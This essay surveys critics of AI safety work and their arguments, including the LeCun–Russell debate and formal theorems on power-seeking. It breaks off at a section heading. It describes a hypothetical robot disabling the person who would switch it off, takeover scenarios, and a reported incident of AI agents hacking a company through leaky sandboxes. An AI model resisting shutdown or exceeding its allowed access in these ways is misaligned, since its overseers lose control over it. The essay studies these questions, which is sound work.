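# Opposition to AI safety work: who the critics are, what they argue, and what effect they have had

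## What AI safety work is, and the different ways of opposing it

AI safety work is research, evaluation and policy meant to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, above all harm from systems that act against what people intend. Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all do some of it. It has always had opponents. They include computer scientists who think the danger is imaginary, philosophers who find the arguments weak, scholars of discrimination who think the subject is a distraction, and investors and politicians who dislike the laws proposed in its name. They have little else in common. A critic may dismiss the danger but still want strict rules, or fear the danger but oppose a particular bill.

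### The alignment problem and the people who work on it

The field's central technical problem is the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because an instruction leaves out most of what a person wants. For example, someone who asks a very capable robot to fetch a coffee also wants it to leave the furniture intact, avoid hurting other customers and stop when told, but is unlikely to say so. A robot that pursued only the stated goal might smash through whatever stood in its way and fight off anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

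People who worry about AI tell the coffee story as a warning. Yann LeCun, an opponent who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, repeated it to mock it, arguing that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out the safeguards. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the passage and replies that drives such as self-preservation can arise without anyone programming them in, because they help with almost any goal. Safety researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.

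Misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) in a coffee robot only damages some furniture. The larger fear is of systems that could outwit the people trying to stop them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave AFP two examples, reported in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. An AI that treats humans as obstacles might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might talk people into starting a nuclear war. Russell added that current systems pose no such threat, and that for the next year or two he worries more about human misuse. Existential risk, the most extreme case, is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

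The meanings of "existential" and "safety" are themselves disputed. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that researchers who study bias and discrimination use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. They add that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing algorithm is not a safety issue for the people it harms.

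Most AI safety research is less dramatic than its vocabulary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has parts on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and control. Much of its contents page would look familiar to an engineer in any field: specify the system's purpose, build it, and verify that it works as specified. Loss of control is one of five headings under risk assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review, gives it a similarly modest place. As IISD summarises it, the report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. This helps explain why its author list includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of the idea that AI is about to escape human control.

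In 2021 Yampolskiy listed the places doing safety research as university centres at MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, companies such as DeepMind, and a few nonprofits, among which he still counted OpenAI. He named no government institutes; Britain and the United States announced theirs in late 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, also have safety teams; Evan Hubinger, for example, leads alignment science at Anthropic. A good share of the field's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Opponents attack this connection as well as the field's arguments.

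### The danger, the research and the rules

A person can object to the claim that advanced AI could escape control, to the research done on that claim, or to the rules proposed because of it. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, separated the first two in the way he chose his subjects, 22 effective altruists with doubts. He asked whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, and whether their movement overrated AI safety as a cause. A "no" to the first or a "yes" to the second was enough to qualify. Someone could therefore take part who found extinction perfectly plausible and still thought the subject got too much attention. (He recruited volunteers from online groups, so the interviews show which doubts exist and not how common they are.)

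LeCun rejects all three. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he blames bad system design for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. He also told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, by which he meant effective altruism. He had earlier told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI at that stage would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. Gizmodo reported the comparison while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist.

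Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, does not belong beside LeCun in lists of sceptics, though he often appears there. His 2023 essay *p(doom)* separates the chance of extinction from the chance of a catastrophe, which it defines as an incident that kills perhaps one percent of humanity or more. Marcus could not construct a realistic story of extinction, but he found it easy to imagine a catastrophe in which criminals betting against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid, Washington wrongly blames Russia, and a war follows. The same year he sat beside OpenAI's Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and, as TRENDS MENA reported, argued for a national or international agency to govern AI.

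Three years later, his position had hardly changed. When a former Anthropic employee warned on television that humanity might not survive the decade, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that nobody had explained how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill everyone. He also attacked the research record, arguing that safety advocates had raised perhaps a billion dollars, by his estimate, without demonstrating a solution to the core problem, and that their "Doomer" talk had mostly made the frontier developers richer. Yet within a month he went on Fox Business to call for more regulation. According to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he expects AI to cost lives and thinks self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks are insufficient. Describing him as an opponent of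 AI safety therefore requires specifying which part of it he opposes.

GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* makes a similar case. It doubts that AI will cause an apocalypse, but warns of AI-assisted hacking and surveillance and concludes that regulation is needed. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage estimates of doom are "absolutely unscientific", but he also urged governments to regulate.

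Other people accept that advanced AI is dangerous but doubt that safety work can succeed, or oppose particular safety laws. Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe, in theory or at least in practice. Altman signed the best-known warning about extinction from AI in 2023, and in 2024 his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Anthropic declined to support the same bill until legislators amended it. A company that warns of disaster and then resists a law meant to prevent it invites suspicion, sometimes deservedly, but the position is coherent because a person can believe the danger is real and still think a particular law is badly targeted.

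### The camps

The dispute involves more than the two groups journalists often describe, one worried about present harms and the other about future catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues call this division a false binary and list open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and venture capitalists among those it leaves out. It also leaves out accelerationists, who hold that faster technological progress is good and that attempts to slow AI do harm. The table below divides the opposition by what each camp claims, though several people could fit in more than one row.

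| Camp | Central claim | Leading holders | Main means of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics about the technology | Dangerous AI is far off, or will be easy to control | Yann LeCun; Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur | Scientific standing, interviews, social media |
| Critics of the power-seeking argument | Capable AI would not seek power by default | J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher; Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers | Journal articles, online essays |
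| "Normal technology" | AI will spread gradually, and ordinary institutions can manage it | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Books, essays, policy advice |
| Critics focused on present harms | Talk of extinction distracts from damage that companies already do | Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist; Emily Bender, a linguist | Research, the press, public statements |
| Sceptics who want regulation | Extinction is unlikely soon, but AI needs binding rules | Gary Marcus | Testimony, broadcasting, a newsletter |
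| Accelerationists and their political allies | Safety rules slow useful progress and help China | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Donald Trump | Lobbying, election spending, public office |
| Opponents of particular bills | The danger is real, but this law is the wrong answer | OpenAI, on SB 1047 | Letters to legislators, lobbying |

The camps with the most developed arguments are mostly not the most powerful. An investor with a large budget may change the law despite having a weak argument, which a philosopher can't do just by refuting a premise. But the camps borrow from one another. For example, politicians who want to dismiss the danger can quote a Turing Award winner.

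### How the dispute developed

Early dismissals came from within computer science. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control over AI. Criticism grew sharper as the worry became better known. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists".

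That September Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI fellows on when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts saw no threat to humanity. Six weeks later Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in the same magazine that the experts were worried. They had the stronger argument on one point, because Etzioni hadn't asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and a fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could still be worried about it. Etzioni was an unlikely opponent. Yampolskiy calls him an early leader in AI safety because of a 1994 paper subtitled "A Call to Arms".

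Until 2023, most of this took place among specialists. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who worked on AI's risks criticized the letter fiercely because, according to Bristow and colleagues, they thought it dwelt on speculation and ignored harm the industry was already doing. In May hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a short statement asking the world to treat extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Their support made the worry harder to dismiss as a fringe view, but it also allowed critics to describe it as a corporate one.

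Party politics entered the debate in 2024. In July the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In a September 2024 revision of their paper, Bristow and colleagues noted that people on both the left and the right took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, and that the divide did not yet entirely follow mainstream party lines.

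By September 2026, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed and put the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how an obscure argument about odds became a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and the public. Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about extinction, but objected that people apparently on the political right were spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Days later, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the United States and China. Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. Trump immediately rejected it, saying America could lose its lead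 over China.

### "Skeptics", "deniers" and the comparison with climate science

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and safety researcher at the University of Louisville, made the first broad attempt to catalogue the objections. His 2021 survey lists 35 of them under six headings. Objections about priorities hold that superintelligence is too distant or that other problems matter more. Technical objections include the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that someone can always switch the machine off. Objections to safety research itself include the complaint that nobody can do it before the dangerous systems exist. One of the ethical objections accepts the danger and welcomes it, on the view that the smarter beings should win. The last two headings are "biased" and "miscellaneous". The survey barely covers opposition to safety laws, which would dominate the dispute within a few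 years. Its only entry devoted to regulation is the objection that regulation will take care of the problem.

The catalogue is useful, but the sorting is less so because it often shifts from the argument to the person making it. Yampolskiy files the complaint that safety work slows down research under "biased", but this is a claim about the effects of safety work, and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. A follow-up, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts the sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes they are wrong before the discussion starts.

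Critics most resent the vocabulary used to describe them. Yampolskiy adapted his definition of "AI risk denial" from descriptions of climate change denial, as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He likened industry doubters to tobacco and oil companies, and one of the remedies he repeated from other work was to "create reputation costs" for misinformation. But he thought "skepticism" was a fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He also called the skeptics smart and ethical people and disclosed his own interest in seeing the safety field flourish. He had been provoked, too, and had collected a page of insults that skeptics had used against safety researchers, from "luddite" to "AI weenies".

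Still, the comparison fails on its most important point, which is consensus. Climate scientists across the whole discipline agree because of measurements. The consensus in Yampolskiy's definition is that of "the AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they already took the risk seriously. He writes in his conclusion that the field grew up outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He is right that the majority of a discipline can be wrong, but it makes no sense to accuse that majority of denying the discipline's consensus.

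People on the other side use the same comparison to argue the opposite. Marcus recalled a computer scientist telling him that "climate change is real and 'AI Risk' is not", as if the subject were a waste of time. Marcus thought this attitude was a mistake, because people had also ridiculed the early warnings about climate change and had been wrong. The parallel is a good reason to listen to warnings about AI, but it does not show that they are correct.

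## Researchers who think dangerous AI is far off or easy to control

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every field, but he disputes that today's methods will get them there. He also thinks people will stay in charge when it happens. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) presents the technical part of this case as a conversation in which James Manyika, a Google executive, asks the questions.

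### What LeCun thinks language models lack

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text. This works because the number of possible words is finite, so the model can give each one a probability. LeCun spent a decade or more trying to do the same with video, hoping that a system able to predict what happens next in a film would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder, because nobody knows how to give a probability to every possible next frame, and earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict most of the detail.

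LeCun proposes that AI systems predict less detail. Physicists can work out the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume because they ignore the position and speed of each molecule. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to learn which details to ignore. It trains two neural networks together. An encoder turns a scene into an abstract summary, and a predictor forecasts the next summary instead of the next image. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder makes prediction trivial by producing the same summary for every scene.

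LeCun wants to use this to build a world model. A world model takes the state of the world at time *t* and a possible action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. A system with one could try out sequences of actions internally and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't plan this way, because it produces one word after another without searching for the best answer. He accepts that newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick among them, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search.

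He also thinks cost limits the usual way of improving language models. Companies pay experts to supply good answers, but the possible questions are endless, and a model that seemed brilliant may fail on a basic question because nobody trained it on that version. He concludes that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that making the models larger will not provide them.

LeCun has a financial interest in this diagnosis. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Capacity reported that in spring 2026 he advised people not to listen to chief executives about AI, because they gain from exaggerating the power of their products. The same caution applies to LeCun, who chairs a company whose investors stand to gain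 if language models are a dead end, though this doesn't make his diagnosis wrong.

### Why he expects people to stay in control

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence merely helps them act on it. LeCun and Zador cited other intelligent species as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expected them to have whatever goals people set.

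Russell thought this missed the point. He and LeCun debated it on Facebook, in a thread that a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell turned his coffee-fetching robot into a small decision problem. The robot gets a reward, *R*, only for delivering coffee. A person nearby will switch it off with probability *p*, unless the robot first presses a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is (1 − *p*)*R* if it leaves the person alone and *R* if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The calculation doesn't involve ambition or an instinct to survive.

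LeCun replied that designers would simply change the objective. In Russell's example, they could add a penalty, *C*, for harming a person, and the robot would then press the button only if *pR* were larger than *C*. He thought leaving out such a term would be like building a car without brakes. If the penalty failed, he argued, operators could add new terms when they noticed bad behaviour, the machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and a second AI with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would win. He expected machines to be easier to govern than people, because laws can only reward or punish a person from outside, while an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

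LeCun and Russell both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about harms that nobody thought to put in the objective. They argued over the example of Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximizing clicks, and later time spent in the app, when problems appeared. Russell thought the example proved LeCun wrong, because competent engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. The example supports LeCun's view that people correct bad objectives, but also Russell's view that competent people can choose bad ones in the first place.

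LeCun's assurance has a larger gap, because it mostly concerns machines that don't exist yet, which would plan towards an explicit objective that engineers can read and edit. The systems now in use are language models, and companies shape their behaviour largely by rating examples of it. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that fine-tuning can stop these models from giving dangerous answers too, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But he had told Manyika that fine-tuning always leaves a long tail of prompts it did not cover. Safety training presumably has the same long tail, in which case his criticism of language models is also a reason to worry about their safety.

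### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun compares AI with jets when he discusses both safety and regulation, and he expects mistakes. In 2023 he told reporters that asking how to make human-level AI safe was as premature as asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, and that turbojets later became extremely reliable, according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity*. On this view, engineers make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing the fault, so they can't do most of the safety work in advance. In his argument with Russell, he mentioned early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts.

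The comparison depends on gradual progress. LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, then a human, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). Engineers would then learn from each system before building a stronger one. He also sees no qualitative difference between AI and earlier technological revolutions, according to an interview summarised in TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*.

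This is a good account of how people will fix most AI failures, but it works less well for the ones that safety researchers fear most. After an air crash, the rest of the world can ground the fleet and look for the fault. Nobody could do the same with an AI system that had gained control of the means to switch it off. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued similarly in the 2019 debate that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. He suspected that LeCun was satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1 percent would amount to about eight million expected deaths, a risk that no aviation regulator would accept.

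LeCun argued that something has to be designed to be an existential threat to humanity in order to be one. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it.

The jet comparison also assumes that engineers won't neglect safeguards. Yet LeCun himself told Forlini that the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in the Hugging Face incident were "leaky and horribly designed", and he calls such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right, but many air crashes were preventable too. If leading laboratories do build safeguards that badly, their good sense can't be the reason to expect AI to be safe.

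In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that people set proper safety standards. He favours rules that cover particular uses of AI and leave research alone, partly because he fears regulatory capture (large companies shaping the rules to keep out competitors) more than extinction, as De Agostini (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*.

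### Marcus and Brooks

Marcus agrees with much of LeCun's diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion, that unreliable machines are a reason for restraint. In November 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known model, he said that such models had no real grasp of what makes sense and were the wrong route to general intelligence. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he urged people to stop giving these models all their attention and predicted that their toxicity problem was "never going to be solved". According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but not the later statement on extinction, and he asked why people who believed in existential risk were working on AI at all.

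In his September 2026 essay, Marcus argued that his question of how AI would actually kill everyone remains unanswered even if machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged. He does not expect machines to want to take over soon, but he presumes they will eventually be superintelligent. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the safety advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt at an answer, but finds it weak on this point. He thinks people who predict extinction underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work.

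Anyone who claims that everyone will die should have to meet this challenge, because killing the whole species is far harder than defeating it. The challenge counts less against the wider worry, because a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will beat them, and because an argument about killing everyone doesn't address existential catastrophes that people would survive.

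Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, mainly doubts that AI will advance as quickly as others expect. He thinks that even a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine (Hiltzik, 2026, *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*). He publishes dated predictions and scores them every January, and his current set runs to January 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), he expects the success of self-driving cars in the United States to depend on Waymo and Zoox alone, and proposes the rate of human intervention as the key measure. In mid-2026 he retired the long tables of predictions he had started in 2018, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

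### How the predictions have fared

The hardest test of the sceptics' view of what AI can do came on November 20, 2026, when Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. Alpöge steered the early approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes this and Yudkowsky's remark that, one week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

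When Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still lacked "level-5" driving, the ability of a car to drive itself anywhere a person could. He said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported the exchange.

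| Date and speaker | Claim | By December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, LeCun | Nobody has a good design for a machine that finds new strategies for its objective in the real world | AI agents had hacked a company on their own | Fair in 2019, now out of date |
| 2021, Marcus | Models like GPT-3 are the wrong route, and their toxicity will never be solved | A language model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis; fine-tuning limits toxic answers without guaranteeing their absence | The first part looks doubtful; the second depends on what "solved" means |
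| Spring 2026, LeCun | AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" | The Riemann proof came within months | Wrong about mathematics |
| November 2026, LeCun | AI has not achieved level-5 driving, and no robot comes close to an 8-year-old | Both remained true | Stands |

LeCun used the 2019 claim to argue that the debate was premature. He said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, it was like arguing about the sex of angels. By that standard, the debate is no longer premature.

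He can partly defend his view of reasoning, because it allows for the Riemann proof. More than a month before the proof, he told his audience in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software. He had also explained the exception in the conversation with Manyika. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a model can grade its own attempts and improve, whereas in most other fields a person has to judge the answer.

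But the exception covers much of what safety researchers fear. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and engineers can measure whether a change to an AI model has improved it. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything people can test clearly, including making AI better at making AI. A system that excelled only at these tasks might still be very dangerous, even if it could not load a dishwasher. The sceptics' examples of robots and cars are accurate, but they give little reason to think software is safe, because software can do harm without a body.

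How far the ability extends is still uncertain, and one proof, however extraordinary, can't settle it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, takes the proof to mean that AI has exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field and lacks only context and know-how, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

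LeCun's claim about scale is also hard to test, because companies no longer rely on scale alone. A sceptic speaking at the World Science Festival argued that most recent progress came from the "harness", the conventional software around the model, so the hypothesis that scale is enough has failed. That may be true, and it matters for deciding which research to fund, but it matters little for judging danger, which depends on what the model and harness can do together.

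The claims about learning from little data hold up best for physical tasks. People who disagreed with LeCun pointed out that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training. This rather supports him, since he says machines lack the general understanding of the physical world that people acquire in childhood. Their better objection was that driverless taxis already carry passengers, so a car can be very useful without reaching level 5.

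The proof also gave the sceptics an argument about control. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything of the kind, but it had no means of doing so, which makes this weak evidence about how a system with those means would behave.

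### What would show either side to be wrong

By the end of the 2019 debate, LeCun had narrowed the disagreement. He proposed that everyone could agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to update it. The remaining dispute was over how likely people were to accidentally build a system with a bad, unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. The clearest evidence against him would therefore be an AI that prevented its operators from correcting it even though they had built the safeguards carefully. A failure caused by a sloppy sandbox would not count, although a long series of such failures would undermine his assumption that people will take care. His claim about scaling would be wrong if a larger language model, with no new idea behind it, could learn to drive or do housework as quickly as a teenager.

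Russell's position is harder to refute because he presents his coffee example as a simple mathematical observation. No experiment could overturn it, but it might turn out to describe few real systems. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thought both sides had confused the issue in 2019. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, given what people believe about a system's goals, that seeking power is its best strategy or that it learns to seek power. That probability should fall if increasingly capable agents accept correction year after year and their failures stay small, so evidence can count against the safety researchers.

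Safety researchers can reply that good behaviour in weak systems reveals little about systems able to stop people from correcting them. Bengio thought it hard to rule out that such systems would exist one day. The reply is reasonable, but safety researchers could use it to dismiss any amount of reassuring evidence unless they also say how capable a well-behaved system would have to be to change their minds.

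## Critics of the argument that capable AI would seek power

Some critics accept that AI may become extremely capable but see no reason to expect it to turn against people. Most of them are philosophers, and they mainly dispute instrumental convergence, the claim Russell illustrated with his coffee robot. Both sides have stated much of their case as premises and theorems, so readers can check where they disagree.

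### The argument in premises

Stephen Omohundro described what he called the basic AI drives in 2008, and Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and safety researcher, expanded the idea into a longer argument in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

1. Companies will build highly capable AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. Intelligence doesn't make a system want anything in particular (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"), and developers will find it hard to give a system exactly the goals they intend.
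3. Power helps with almost any goal. A system can do more if it stays switched on, keeps its goals, and has more resources and options.
4. Many capable systems will therefore pursue power.
5. Some will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.
6. At least one will succeed.

Few of the critics spend much effort on the third premise. Gallow thinks some versions of it are true by definition, because an ability acquired for free is never a disadvantage, but he adds that the same is true of free birthday candles. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

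The argument's later steps are more vulnerable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone can also want a monthly salary without wanting to rule the world. So showing that AI would want some power doesn't show that it would want enough to be catastrophic. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the worry, similarly concede that a state can seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because it cares a little about the people who live in those rival states.

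### A theorem about shutdown

Turner complained that neither side of the 2019 debate had discussed how likely power-seeking was. He and his co-authors tried to supply the mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and asked which moves would be best for most ways of assigning those rewards.

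Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or continue and then settle permanently in any of three other states. In the long run, only the final state matters. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is therefore best with probability 1/4, and continuing is best with probability 3/4. With 99 other states instead of three, shutting down would be best with probability 1/100.

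The theorem holds even without a random draw. Any four different rewards, say 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on shutdown in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the rewards, at least as many reshuffles make it best to end up elsewhere as make it best to end up in any given final state. An agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else, so they concluded that the best plans tend to avoid shutdown.

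They define the power of a state *s* by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward from the best possible plan, E is the average over possible rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The position from which the agent can choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

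Power in this sense means having options, and one agent can gain it without others losing it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best plans would tend to involve gathering resources to the detriment of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. They also noted that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

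### Why the count says little about trained systems

Developers train AI systems toward particular goals rather than choosing the goals at random. Suppose a developer trains the agent in the example to accept shutdown, and the training works in 95 attempts out of 100. Shutdown is then the best state for the agent at least 95 times in 100, however many other states there are. The answer of one in four assumed that all four states were equally likely to be best, but training is meant to make some more likely than others.

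Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build a system, but the danger depends on what those people are likely to build. His 2026 paper illustrates this with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Thorstad could rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reshuffling his values would favour one of these crimes. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The reshuffled values would matter only if his upbringing could easily have produced them.

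His cleverest objection is that the count depends on how one describes the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with ten harmless states in a place he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If each state's value is drawn independently, the best state is now in Dreamland 10 times out of 13. If this reasoning is sound, anyone can make an AI safe by telling it about enough harmless states. If it is unsound, because a clever agent would see that the ten states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown.

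Thorstad's objections to the count succeed, but they only remove a reason to expect danger and don't give a reason to expect safety. Training could also make shutdown the best option less than one time in four. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a deliberately chosen reward that it gets only for delivering coffee, so being switched off first is never its best option.

Thorstad therefore also needs grounds for thinking that training will go well enough. He argues that the theorems describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. To show that real systems are different, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.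 This is weak evidence, because a model that rejects a terrible plan when asked about it might still follow one in the middle of a long task. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to say so.

### Gallow's test with random goals

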